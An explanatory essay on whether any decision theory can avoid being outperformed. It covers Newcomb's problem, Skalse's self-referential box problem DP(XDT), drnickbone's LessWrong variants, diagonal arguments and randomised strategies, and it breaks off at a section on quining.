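# Can any decision theory be unbeatable? The argument that every theory loses somewhere

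## What is a decision theory, and what would it mean for one never to be beaten?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the outcomes are uncertain. Philosophers, statisticians and economists all work on it. Some want to predict what people will do, and others want to work out what people ought to do. This section is about the second, normative project. A particular decision theory is a rule that takes a description of a decision problem, together with the beliefs and values of the agent facing it, and marks some of the available acts as permitted.

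Several such rules compete, and their defenders often argue for them by comparing how much the followers of each theory gain in the same problem. A theory whose followers never did worse than those of another theory would have a strong claim to be the right one. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, argued that no theory can have that record, because for any theory one can describe a problem in which its followers end up poorer than the followers of some other theory.

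### Acts, states and payoffs

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. She can choose between two *acts*, carrying it or leaving it behind. The part of the world outside her control may be in either of two *states*, rain or no rain. Each pairing of an act with a state yields an *outcome*, and the outcome's *utility*, or payoff, is a number that measures how much she wants it. She thinks rain is 60 percent likely.

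| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The last column gives the *expected utility*, or expected value, of each act: the average of its payoffs, with each payoff weighted by its probability. Leaving the umbrella, for instance, comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. In general

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent does A. The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, so she takes the umbrella.

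The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose she scores being dry but encumbered at 4, being wet at 2 and being dry and free at 8. She ranks the outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Writers therefore often state payoffs in money and stipulate that the agent values every further dollar equally. The stipulation also helps in comparing how well followers of different theories do. If utility measures only one person's preferences, nothing determines whether ten units for Alice are worth as much as ten units for Bob, but if both care only about dollars, an observer can count what each of them receives.

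Most of the disagreement between theories comes from P_A(o). In the umbrella case, supposing the act makes no difference to the probability of rain, because carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor is evidence of it. The supposition does matter in a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, where a student decides not to study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it. His mistake is to hold the chance of passing fixed when studying would raise it. The probabilities therefore have to vary with the act, but they can do so in two ways, because an act may cause a state or merely be evidence for it. For example, heads on one toss of a coin with an unknown bias is evidence that the next toss will land heads, but does not cause it.

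### Newcomb's problem and three ways to answer it

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which a choice is evidence of an outcome it does not cause, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor with a good record examined her and forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The predictor has now gone, and the agent knows all of this except the forecast.

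| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that fifty-seven years of debate on Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus. He also states some conditions that other writers tend to assume. The agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, she cares only about the money, and she plays only once, so she has no reason to build a reputation for later rounds.

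An agent who follows *evidential decision theory* (EDT) reads P_A(o) as ordinary conditional probability, so she picks the act she would be happiest to learn she had performed. She takes one box because, if the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while two-boxing has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

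An agent who follows *causal decision theory* (CDT) considers only what her act would cause, and nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box. Whatever probability p she gives to the million being there, she values one-boxing at p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000 more, so she takes both boxes.

*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is a newer proposal, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out in *Functional Decision Theory*. They ask the agent to treat her choice as the output of a fixed procedure, and to choose the output that would have the best results wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. A good predictor has in effect worked through the procedure already, so she supposes that the forecast would differ if her choice did. She therefore calculates the same values as the follower of EDT, $990,000 and $11,000, and takes one box.

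Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes EDT as choosing the act a that maximises E(U | A = a), the expected payoff given that the agent does a, and CDT as choosing the a that maximises E(U(a)), the expected payoff if an outside intervention set her act to a. An FDT agent also imagines an intervention, but on the output of her decision procedure instead of on her bodily act. This intervention is the least worked-out part of the theory. If a procedure outputs "one box", "what if it had output two?" is a question about a mathematical impossibility, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory general account of such questions.

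EDT and CDT conflict even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher conditional expected value if the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. Neal uses this low threshold to describe versions of the problem that experimenters could stage with current methods.

### Outperformed, never outperformed, undominated

Let many followers of each theory face Newcomb's problem with the 99 percent predictor. The one-boxers go home with $990,000 on average and the two-boxers with $11,000, so in a plain sense CDT loses there to both its rivals. (Whether the two-boxers have thereby chosen badly is a separate dispute.)

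Sjölander complains that authors often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He measures a theory by how a population would fare if everyone in it were made to follow the theory, say by education or policy. Yudkowsky and Soares use the average payoff of an agent who faces the same problem repeatedly. Given a measure of this kind, let V(T, P) be the expected payoff of the followers of theory T in problem P. Three different claims about T are easy to confuse.

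- A rival R *outperforms* T in problem P if V(R, P) > V(T, P).
- T is *never outperformed* over a set of problems if no rival outperforms it in any problem of the set.
- T is *undominated* over a set of problems if no rival dominates it. A rival *dominates* T if that one rival does at least as well as T in every problem of the set and better in at least one.

In each of two toy problems, an agent presses either a left or a right button. In Problem 1, the left button pays 10 and the right pays nothing. In Problem 2, the right button pays 10 and the left pays nothing. Theory A is "always press left" and theory B is "always press right", so an agent following A earns more in Problem 1 and an agent following B earns more in Problem 2.

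| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 10 | 0 |
| Theory B | 0 | 10 |

A outperforms B by 10 in Problem 1, and B outperforms A in Problem 2. Neither dominates the other, because a theory that dominates another must do at least as well in every problem. If these are the only two theories, both are undominated even though each loses once.

Now add theory C, "press whichever button pays".

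| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 10 | 0 |
| Theory B | 0 | 10 |
| Theory C | 10 | 10 |

C equals A in Problem 1 and beats it in Problem 2, so C dominates A, and by the same reasoning it dominates B. A and B are now dominated even though neither has changed, because whether a theory is undominated depends on which rivals and problems are being compared. C is undominated because it is never outperformed in these two problems, and a rival that dominated it would have to outperform it in at least one. But an undominated theory can still be outperformed, as A and B each were in one problem before C was added.

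Like A and B, two theories that philosophers actually defend can each outperform the other in a different problem. EDT outperforms CDT in Newcomb's problem, and CDT outperforms EDT in the *smoking lesion* problem. In the second problem, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion of the arteries makes people love smoking and, 99 percent of the time, gives them lung cancer. Smoking is worth the equivalent of $1,000 to the agent, not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000, and she cannot tell whether she has the lesion. A follower of EDT abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has it. A follower of CDT smokes because abstaining would not remove a lesion she already has, and she ends up $1,000 better off for the same risk of cancer.

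Yudkowsky and Soares put FDT in the position of C. An agent who follows FDT one-boxes because the forecast depends on her decision procedure, and smokes because the lesion does not depend on it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what FDT implies, it dominates both CDT and EDT over this pair of problems. Defenders of EDT have refined it so that the agent smokes, but she then also takes both boxes, as a follower of CDT does.

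An older use of "dominates" applies to acts, and it often causes confusion. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it pays $1,000 more whichever prediction was made. This kind of dominance compares two acts state by state within one problem, whereas dominance between theories compares two rules across many problems. The two comparisons can favor different choices, since agents who take the dominant act in Newcomb's problem end up with less money than those who don't.

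Statisticians also use "dominate" for decision rules. In *Statistical Decision Theory*, Rougier (2017) defines one rule as dominating another when its expected loss is no greater for any value of the unknown quantity and smaller for at least one. This matches the definition above, with values of the unknown quantity in place of problems. Statisticians call a rule "admissible" if no other rule dominates it. Rougier warns that an admissible rule need not dominate an inadmissible one, and the same is true of decision theories. For example, if three theories have payoffs (10, 0), (9, 0) and (0, 10) over two problems, the first dominates the second. The third is undominated, but it does not dominate the second because its payoff in the first problem is 9 lower. Someone who learns that her theory is dominated therefore knows that a better one exists, but not yet which one, and switching to just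 any undominated theory could leave her worse off in some problems.

### The thesis

With these terms fixed, the claim that every theory loses somewhere has an exact form. Let XDT stand for an arbitrary decision theory.

For every XDT there is a problem P and a rival YDT such that V(YDT, P) > V(XDT, P).

The problem and the rival can both differ depending on which theory is being challenged. The rival, YDT, need not be a sensible theory on other problems. The thesis is that every theory, including YDT, is outperformed somewhere, and it does not rank any theory as the best.

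If any imaginable problem counts, it is easy to show that every theory loses somewhere. For a given theory, XDT, a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everybody except followers of XDT. Yudkowsky and Soares accept such cases while arguing for their own theory: "No one decision theory outperforms all others in all settings". They hope that some theory might match or beat every rival in *fair* problems, roughly those whose payoffs depend only on what the agent does in them and not on which theory led her to do it. Skalse argues against that hope, which he takes to require a theory whose followers do at least as well as anyone else in every fair problem. An online post, *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, makes a similar claim about agents instead of theories: for any agent, one can construct a problem and a competing agent that outperforms it.

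The button problems cannot establish the interesting form of the thesis. The payoff of each act in them does not depend on which theory the agent follows, so a theory like C can pick the better act every time. Beating an arbitrary theory in a fair problem requires a problem that varies with the theory it targets. In Skalse's DP(XDT), for example, the agent chooses between two boxes, and the content of the closed box depends on what XDT permits in that same choice.

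The thesis could be true without every theory being dominated. That stronger claim requires that for every XDT there is a single YDT that does at least as well in *every* problem and better in at least one. A and B on their own are a small example where the thesis holds and the stronger claim fails. It is a further question whether every theory has its own C once the problems may depend on the theories.

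## How can a losing case be built for any decision theory?

Skalse builds a losing case from two boxes. An open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $2,000 or nothing. The agent may take only one. Whoever prepared the boxes first worked out what XDT permits in this problem. If XDT permits taking the closed box, they left it empty. Otherwise, they put $2,000 in it. At the outset, the agent knows all of this except what XDT permits.

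Skalse calls the problem DP(XDT). Replacing XDT with an actual theory gives that theory its own problem, such as DP(CDT) or DP(EDT).

The person who fills the boxes only has to apply XDT to a description of the problem, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem has to forecast what a particular agent will do. Applying XDT ought to be possible if it is a rule that agents can use. She can fill the boxes before she knows who will be choosing, and they contain the same money whether the chooser follows XDT or another theory. Some theories give advice that depends on the agent's initial beliefs. For those theories, Skalse includes the beliefs in the rule for filling the boxes, so that the closed box is full if the theory forbids an agent with beliefs D from taking it.

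### What XDT can permit

Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory permits at least one act in every problem. XDT must then permit only the open box, only the closed box, or either.

Suppose XDT permits only the open box. The closed box then holds $2,000, and a follower of XDT gets $1,000. Let YDT be a theory that permits only the closed box here. Its followers get $2,000, which is $1,000 more.

If XDT permits only the closed box, that box is empty and XDT's followers get nothing. This time YDT permits only the open box, so its followers are again $1,000 ahead.

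If XDT permits taking either box, the closed box is still empty, because XDT permits taking it. A follower of XDT may get $1,000 from the open box or nothing from the closed one. YDT permits taking only the open box, so its followers are sure to get the $1,000.

| XDT permits | Closed box holds | Follower of XDT gets | Follower of YDT gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the open box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
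| Only the closed box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

The result in the bottom row is weaker than the other two. A follower of XDT who takes the closed box with probability p gets $1,000 × (1 − p) on average, so she does worse than a follower of YDT if p is above zero and ties if it is zero. But Skalse sets out to refute the claim that anyone who follows XDT does at least as well as everyone else, and here someone can follow XDT exactly and leave with nothing. A defender of XDT might answer that sensible followers will take the open box. That adds a tie-breaker to XDT, which makes it a new theory that permits only the open box. In the new theory's own version of the problem, the closed box holds $2,000 and its followers leave the money there.

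Skalse makes a slip when he returns to theories that permit either box. He says that if a theory allows its followers to take the closed box with probability 1, the box will contain $2,000, so a follower who takes it does as well as anyone. But by his original rule, the box is empty and this follower gets nothing, while a follower who is certain to take the open box does as well as anyone. His remark would be correct if the box-filler left the closed box empty only when XDT *requires* the agent to take it. The argument still works, since under both rules some followers of a permissive theory do as well as anyone and others end up $1,000 short.

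### EDT and FDT in their own problems

In DP(EDT), a follower of EDT knows that she follows EDT. If she learned that she had taken the closed box, she would infer that EDT permits taking it and that the box is therefore empty. Learning that she had taken the open box would be better news, because it would mean she gets $1,000. EDT therefore permits only the open box, so the closed box holds $2,000, and a rival who takes it gets twice as much as she does.

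Once she concludes that EDT forbids taking the closed box, she can infer that it contains $2,000, but she still can't profit from this reasoning. EDT values an act by what would be likely if she performed it. On the supposition that she takes the closed box, EDT must permit taking it, because she follows EDT, and so the box is empty.

Being unsure how reliably she follows EDT could lead her to prefer the closed box. Let r be her probability that the closed box is full, given that she takes it. The closed box is then worth $2,000 × r to her, and she prefers it to the open one if r is above one half. Her r could be that high if she thought that taking the closed box would more likely be a slip than a choice that EDT permits. But then EDT does permit an agent with her beliefs to take the closed box, so a box-filler who uses the version of the rule that specifies the agent's beliefs will have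 left it empty.

FDT gives the same verdict in DP(FDT) for a different reason. Its follower asks, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" The box-filler worked through that same function before filling the closed box. If the output were "closed", the box would be empty and the agent would get nothing, while the output "open" would bring her $1,000. So she takes the open box, leaving $2,000 in the closed one. A CDT follower who knows what FDT permits here regards the $2,000 as already in the closed box and takes it.

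In Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts the million in the box that followers of FDT decide to take. In DP(FDT), the closed box contains the large sum only if FDT forbids taking it, so FDT's followers can't get more than $1,000, whatever the function outputs. The same limit applies to followers of any theory in that theory's own problem. Followers of EDT and FDT both get the full $1,000 in theirs, but followers of rival theories still get twice as much.

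### CDT finds no stable belief

A follower of CDT assumes that her choice cannot affect what is in the closed box. Let q be her credence, or degree of belief, that it holds $2,000. She values the closed box at $2,000 × q and the open box at $1,000. CDT therefore permits only the closed box if q is above one half, only the open box if q is below one half, and either box if q is exactly one half.

In DP(CDT) she also knows how the box-filler used CDT, and this knowledge undermines whatever credence she starts with. Suppose she starts at q = 0.8. The closed box is then worth $1,600 to her, so CDT permits taking it. But the box is empty if CDT permits taking it, so she should lower q to 0. At q = 0 CDT permits only the open box, which means the closed box is full and she should raise q to 1. CDT then permits the closed box again, so she should lower q back to 0. She can't settle at q = 0.5 either,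 because there CDT permits both boxes, which again means the closed one is empty.

Even if she stops deliberating early, she ends up with $1,000 less than the other box would have given her. If she acts at q = 0.8, she takes the closed box and finds it empty, provided that the box-filler applied CDT to an agent with that credence. If she acts at q = 0.3, she values the closed box at $600, so she takes the open one and leaves $2,000 behind.

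*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) discusses the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a problem whose payoffs are those of DP(XDT) divided by $2,000. One option pays 1/2 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this problem, picks the certain option, and 0 otherwise. Standard Bayesian decision theory requires an agent to choose the option with the highest expected value, and it assumes that she has already worked out all the logical consequences of what she knows, including what her own program will do. If the program picks the certain option, the other option pays 1, so she should have taken that one. If it picks the other option, that option pays 0, so she should have taken the certain one. The paper concludes that no agent can comply with the standard theory in this problem, and it proposes a weaker requirement, that agents who face decision problems repeatedly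 learn to choose well in the limit.

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the payoff depends on the program of whichever agent is choosing, so no agent can get more than 1/2. The case therefore does not show one theory outperforming another. In DP(XDT), the box-filler consults the same theory no matter who is choosing, so an agent who follows a different theory can collect the larger sum.

Some philosophers respond to unstable cases like DP(CDT) by also requiring that an act be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best once the agent supposes that she has decided on it. Ratificationism, which Skalse traces to Richard Jeffrey's work of 1965, permits only ratifiable acts, and in some problems there are none. Skalse counts such a theory as unsatisfactory because it then permits nothing, and he notes that a refinement by Andy Egan, lexical ratificationism, always permits something. Permitting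 nothing would not win the money either, because if a theory permits neither box, the closed box is full by Skalse's rule but the theory does not permit taking it.

### Repairing the theory

The obvious fix is to add an exception to EDT. Let EDT+ be the theory "follow EDT, except in DP(EDT), where you take the closed box". The contents of the closed box in DP(EDT) depend on EDT, not EDT+, so the box is full, and followers of EDT+ get the $2,000 that followers of EDT miss.

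But EDT+ is also a decision theory, so it has its own problem, DP(EDT+), in which the contents of the closed box depend on what EDT+ permits. The exception doesn't apply there, because it covers only DP(EDT). A follower of EDT+ therefore falls back on EDT's reasoning. She knows that she follows EDT+, infers that the closed box would be empty if she took it, and takes the open one. The closed box holds $2,000, so EDT+ loses by $1,000, just as EDT did in DP(EDT).

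A second exception, for DP(EDT+), produces EDT++, which loses in DP(EDT++). Adding the whole infinite series of exceptions at once would produce a theory that does well in every problem in the series, but its own problem would not be in the series. Adding the clause "and in this theory's own problem, take the closed box" would not help either. A theory with that clause permits taking the closed box, so the box-filler leaves it empty and the open box has more money. If the clause has "open" in place of "closed", the box-filler puts $2,000 in the closed box, which is more than the open box holds, and the theory's followers leave it.

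Skalse repairs an arbitrary theory XDT by defining XDT+, which is XDT with the added instruction to take the closed box in DP(XDT). Under his original rule, this works only if XDT forbids the closed box, as EDT and FDT do. If XDT permits it, the box is empty, and the instruction should be to take the open box instead. With this correction, XDT+ gets the best available result in DP(XDT) whatever XDT permits there, but it still faces its own problem, DP(XDT+).

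### The argument's origin

A version of this argument appeared in 2012, nine years before Skalse's paper, when the pseudonymous writer drnickbone posted *Problematic Problems for TDT* on the online forum LessWrong. TDT, or timeless decision theory, is a forerunner of FDT that Yudkowsky proposed. An agent following TDT, like one following FDT, chooses as if it were fixing the output of a computation that others may also be running. TDT's supporters hoped that it would outperform CDT wherever someone can predict what the agent will do, but drnickbone described two problems in which it seems to do worse.

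One losing case is a variant of Newcomb's problem. Omega, a perfectly truthful being with great powers of prediction, presents the agent with two boxes. Box A always holds $1,000. Omega announces that before the agent came in, it simulated an agent running TDT in this same problem. If the simulated agent took only box B, Omega put $1,000,000 in that box. If it took both boxes, Omega left box B empty.

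A follower of TDT treats her own choice and the simulated agent's choice as outputs of the same computation, so she takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. A follower of CDT can work out that the simulated agent took one box and that the million is therefore already in box B, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If Omega put nearly $1,000,000 in box A, the follower of CDT would earn almost twice as much as the follower of TDT.

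Not every theory loses in this variant. If Omega simulates a follower of CDT, the simulated agent takes both boxes and Omega leaves box B empty. Followers of CDT then get $1,000, which is the most anyone can get.

drnickbone's other problem generalises better. Omega presents ten boxes, and the agent may take only one. Omega has simulated a follower of TDT many times, found the box that the simulated agent is least likely to take, and put $1,000,000 in it. If several boxes tie for least likely, the money goes in the one with the lowest number. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be above one tenth, so a follower of TDT has at most a 10 percent chance of picking the right box. She reaches 10 percent by choosing at random with equal probabilities. All ten boxes then tie, and the money goes in box 1. Everyone else can work this out and take box 1 for a certain $1,000,000, against an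 average of $100,000 for followers of TDT. With more boxes the gap widens.

A commenter on the post pointed out that the ten-box problem doesn't depend on TDT in particular. Omega can simulate a follower of any theory XDT, and a follower of some other theory YDT with enough computing power can run the same simulation and find the money. The commenter concluded that there may be no best decision theory. Skalse's paper later used the same two labels and reached the same conclusion. drnickbone had come close to this in the post itself, observing that if Omega revealed exactly which program it had simulated, each version of TDT would lose on the problem matched to it. He considered his two problems at least as fair as Newcomb's, because the reward depends only on which boxes the agent takes.

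A winner can differ very little from a loser. One commenter in the discussion imagined two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, identical except for a line of source code that states the program's name and doesn't affect how it runs. Omega discloses that it simulated Alice. Alice can't tell herself apart from the simulated agent, so she takes one box. Bob can see that Omega simulated a different program and concludes that Alice takes one box whatever he does, so he takes both boxes and earns $1,000 more than Alice.

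Another participant worried that this trick would hurt Bob in other problems, such as the prisoner's dilemma. There, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Two followers of TDT can cooperate because each treats the two choices as a single one. If Bob regards his choices as separate from Alice's, he may lose that benefit. The defender of the trick replied that the dilemma puts Alice and Bob in symmetrical positions, so Bob could treat their choices as linked there and as separate when he faces Omega. Even if the defender is right, Omega can simulate Bob instead, and then Bob loses.

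### A diagonal argument

Other forum users have shortened the argument to a few lines. They treat a decision theory as a function F that takes the description of a problem and returns "yes" or "no". They then pose a problem in which the winning answer is whichever one F does not give to it. F gives the wrong answer, and a function that gives the opposite answer wins.

Mathematicians call this a *diagonal argument*. Georg Cantor used one to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence of zeros and ones. For any such list, he built a sequence that differs from the first one at the first position, from the second at the second position, and so on, so it can't be on the list. To see the same pattern in Skalse's problem, imagine a list of theories that each permit exactly one box in every problem of this kind. In the table below, each row is a theory and each column is the problem that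 belongs to one of those theories. The entries are invented.

| | DP(T1) | DP(T2) | DP(T3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 permits | **open** | closed | open |
| T2 permits | closed | **open** | open |
| T3 permits | open | closed | **closed** |
| Better box | closed | closed | open |

The bold entries on the diagonal show what each theory permits in its own problem. The box-filler makes the other box the better one, so the bottom row is the diagonal with every entry reversed. T1 and T2 each pick the better box in some column, but no theory can do so in its own. A theory T4 that followed the bottom row would win in all three problems, but it would lose in its own problem, DP(T4), which adds a fourth column.

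Alan Turing used a similar argument to prove that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. He supposed that such a program existed and constructed another that does the opposite of whatever the first one predicts about it. The commenters under drnickbone's post preferred a comparison with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some true sentence unprovable. A mathematician can add that sentence as a new axiom, but then another true sentence is unprovable from the enlarged set. One commenter compared this to repairing TDT, making essentially the same argument as the one about XDT+.

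The description of DP(XDT) may seem circular because it refers to what XDT permits in DP(XDT). Gödel's unprovable sentence refers to itself in much the same way, and logicians have exact methods for constructing such sentences. Formal versions of the argument in provability logic use these methods. The informal version assumes that XDT yields a verdict, which is doubtful if an agent tries to apply XDT by first working out what XDT permits.

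The argument also needs a set of problems that includes one about the theory itself. If the problems were a fixed, finite list that didn't refer to any theory, someone could write down the best act for each, and a theory made up of those answers would never lose. This is why theory C, "press whichever button pays", was safe in the button problems.

Before the LessWrong discussion, Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, noted a structural analogy between decision problems that refer to themselves and paradoxes about truth, such as "this sentence is false". He thought that principles about truth could help clarify principles about rationality. The *Introduction* (2010) to *Paradoxes of Belief and Strategic Rationality* adapts one of his examples. Rowena offers Columna either box A, which is empty, or box B, which holds $100, and promises a $1,000 bonus if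 Columna chooses irrationally. Both are ideal reasoners, and Rowena always keeps her promises. If taking A is irrational, it earns Columna $1,000, which beats the $100 from rationally choosing B, so taking A looks rational. But if taking A is rational, it earns nothing, and Columna should have taken B.

Rowena's promise depends on which choice really is rational, so the example ends in a paradox. If she instead promises the bonus for any choice that XDT does not permit, the payoffs no longer depend on what is rational, and the offer becomes another losing case for XDT. If XDT permits only B, its followers get $100, while anyone who takes A gets $1,000. If it permits only A, its followers get nothing, while anyone who takes B gets $1,100. If it permits both, no choice earns the bonus, and a follower who takes A gets $100 less than one who takes B.

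## Can a theory escape by choosing at random or by being hard to compute?

Skalse's box-filler leaves the closed box empty if XDT permits taking it. Followers of XDT lose little under this rule if the theory makes them randomise. Suppose XDT requires them to take the closed box with 1 percent probability and the open box otherwise. The closed box is then empty, so they get $990 on average, only $10 less than the $1,000 a rival gets by always taking the open box.

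Some theorists have independent reasons to recommend randomising. In a case called Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death is waiting in the city where he predicted the man would be. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives survival a value of 10 and death a value of 0, and has Death pick each city with the same probability as the man does. The man gets 0 if he is certain to choose one city, but he averages 5, the most he can get, if he chooses each with equal probability.

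### A threshold for mixed choices

Theories that randomise also lose if the box-filler follows a different rule. Let p be the probability with which XDT requires its followers to take the closed box. The box-filler puts $2,000 in the closed box if p is below one half and leaves it empty otherwise.

If p is below one half, a follower of XDT gets 2,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000 + 1,000p dollars on average. A rival who takes the closed box gets $2,000, so the follower's average shortfall is 1,000(1 − p) dollars, which is more than $500. If p is one half or higher, the closed box is empty and the follower gets 1,000(1 − p) dollars on average. A rival who takes the open box gets $1,000, so the average shortfall is 1,000p dollars, which is at least $500.

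| p | Closed box holds | Follower of XDT gets | Best rival gets | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.25 | $2,000 | $1,250 | $2,000 | $750 |
| 0.49 | $2,000 | $1,490 | $2,000 | $510 |
| 0.5 | $0 | $500 | $1,000 | $500 |
| 0.75 | $0 | $250 | $1,000 | $750 |
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Every mixture therefore costs XDT's followers at least $500. They earn most when p is just below one half, but no value of p is best, because 0.499 pays more than 0.49, and 0.4999 pays still more. A theory that permits only the best available mixture would therefore permit no mixture. Bell and colleagues note that an optimal policy may not exist if payoffs jump as the probabilities change.

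Suppose XDT permits several mixtures, and the box-filler puts the $2,000 in the closed box only if all of them have p below one half. When the box is full, every follower is more than $500 short. When it is empty, some permitted mixture leaves a follower at least $500 short, though another may cost her little or nothing.

### More boxes

With more boxes, the loss can be a larger share of the prize. drnickbone's ten-box problem puts the prize in the box that a follower of XDT, the target theory, is least likely to take. If there are n boxes and the prize is M dollars, the follower has at most a 1/n chance of finding it and gets at most M/n on average, while a rival who knows where it is gets M. With a thousand boxes and a $1 million prize, the follower gets at most $1,000 on average and the rival gets $1 million.

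The rival's success depends on drnickbone's rule that ties go to the lowest-numbered box. If XDT gave every box the same probability and Omega broke the tie by a secret lottery instead, a rival would also have only a 1/n chance, and XDT would not be outperformed. A practical drawback of the lowest-number rule is that a tiny departure from equal probabilities can move the prize to another box, so a rival must know XDT's probabilities precisely enough to detect that departure.

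In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) proved a matching theorem about an agent's expectations of her own choice. He divides the agent into an epistemic system, which forms beliefs by the laws of probability, and a decision system, which picks the act. The epistemic system is uncertain what the decision system will do. Hoang assumes it gives each option a probability above zero, because an expected payoff conditional on an act with probability zero is undefined.

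His theorem states that for any n there is a problem with n options in which every such agent thinks she will choose badly with probability at least 1 − 1/n. In the proof, Omega has the same data and prior beliefs as the agent's epistemic system, so it can calculate how likely she thinks she is to take each box. It puts a reward in the lowest-numbered box that she thinks she has at most a 1/n chance of taking. She can do the same calculation, so she knows which box holds the reward, but she still gives herself at most a 1/n chance of taking it.

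Hoang's probabilities are the agent's credences about her choice, so the theorem covers an agent who never tosses a coin but can't foresee what she will do. But it doesn't compare her with someone who follows another theory, and it doesn't limit what she actually wins, because her decision system might take the right box even if she didn't expect it to.

### What the box-filler has to know

The box-filler in these problems needs to know the probabilities with which XDT's followers choose, but not how any particular coin toss will turn out. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, make a related point about their Adversarial Offer, in which a seller offers two boxes for $1 each and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not take, and her predictions are right 75 percent of the time. If he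 buys a box, he loses 25 cents on average. If he picks one by tossing a coin that she can't predict, he finds $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that she could predict his decision to toss a coin as easily as any other decision, and leave both boxes empty when she expects him to toss it.

If the buyer is a computer program without access to outside randomness, and the seller knows its code and inputs, she can predict even its supposedly random choices. If it has a source of randomness that she can't predict, she may still be able to read the probabilities from the code. Bell and colleagues caution that extracting exact probabilities may not be feasible in general. She can instead estimate them by running the program many times, which makes the payoffs change smoothly with the probabilities.

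The jump is essential. Suppose the box-filler can't determine p, so she runs XDT once and puts $2,000 in the closed box if that run picks the open one. The closed box is then full with probability 1 − p, so it is worth 2,000(1 − p) dollars on average. At p = 0.5 that is $1,000, the same as the open box. Followers of every theory then get $1,000 on average whichever box they take, so no rival does better than XDT. Running XDT 1,001 times and going by the majority doesn't help the box-filler, because with p = 0.5 the closed box is still full half the time.

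An equal mixture is *ratifiable* in this sampled version, because neither box is better if the agent supposes that she is using that mixture. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the payoffs change continuously with the probabilities. A theory that always prescribes such a policy would therefore escape every sampled version of its own problem. But its followers would earn less than one-boxers in Newcomb's problem, where the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

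A theory that instead prescribes the mixture with the highest average payoff would still lose in the sampled version. Followers of XDT earn an average of 1,000(1 − p)(1 + 2p) dollars there, which peaks at $1,125 when p = 0.25. The closed box is then worth $1,500 on average, so a rival who takes it is $375 ahead on average.

### Theories whose advice depends on prior beliefs

When a theory's advice depends on an agent's prior beliefs, Skalse writes those beliefs into the problem. Each set of beliefs therefore has its own problem, and a follower of the theory with other beliefs may do well in it. For example, suppose Ann and Beth both follow CDT and act on their initial credences that the closed box is full, which are 0.8 for Ann and 0.3 for Beth. CDT requires Ann to choose the closed box and Beth to choose the open one. In the problem built for Ann's beliefs, the closed box is empty, so Ann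 gets nothing and Beth gets $1,000, the most anyone can get. In the problem built for Beth's beliefs, the closed box is full, so Beth gets $1,000 and Ann gets $2,000.

Neither problem makes every follower of CDT do worse than a rival, but Skalse's argument needs only one follower who does. A single problem could cover every follower if the box-filler found out each chooser's prior beliefs and applied CDT to them. Each follower would then do worse than a rival with the same beliefs. The contents of the closed box would depend on the chooser's beliefs, but still not on the theory the chooser follows.

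An agent who keeps her beliefs secret makes it less likely that anyone will build her losing case, but the case can still be described. Hoang makes a stronger assumption, that his agent is certain Omega knows her data and her prior. If she is only nearly certain, his bound of 1 − 1/n drops by an amount that shrinks to zero as her confidence approaches certainty.

### How a problem can refer to a verdict on itself

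The box-filler applies XDT to a description of the problem, and that description has to say how she fills the box. So the description seems to need to contain a copy of itself, which contains another copy, and so on forever.

Programmers avoid this with a technique called *quining*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Consider this instruction:

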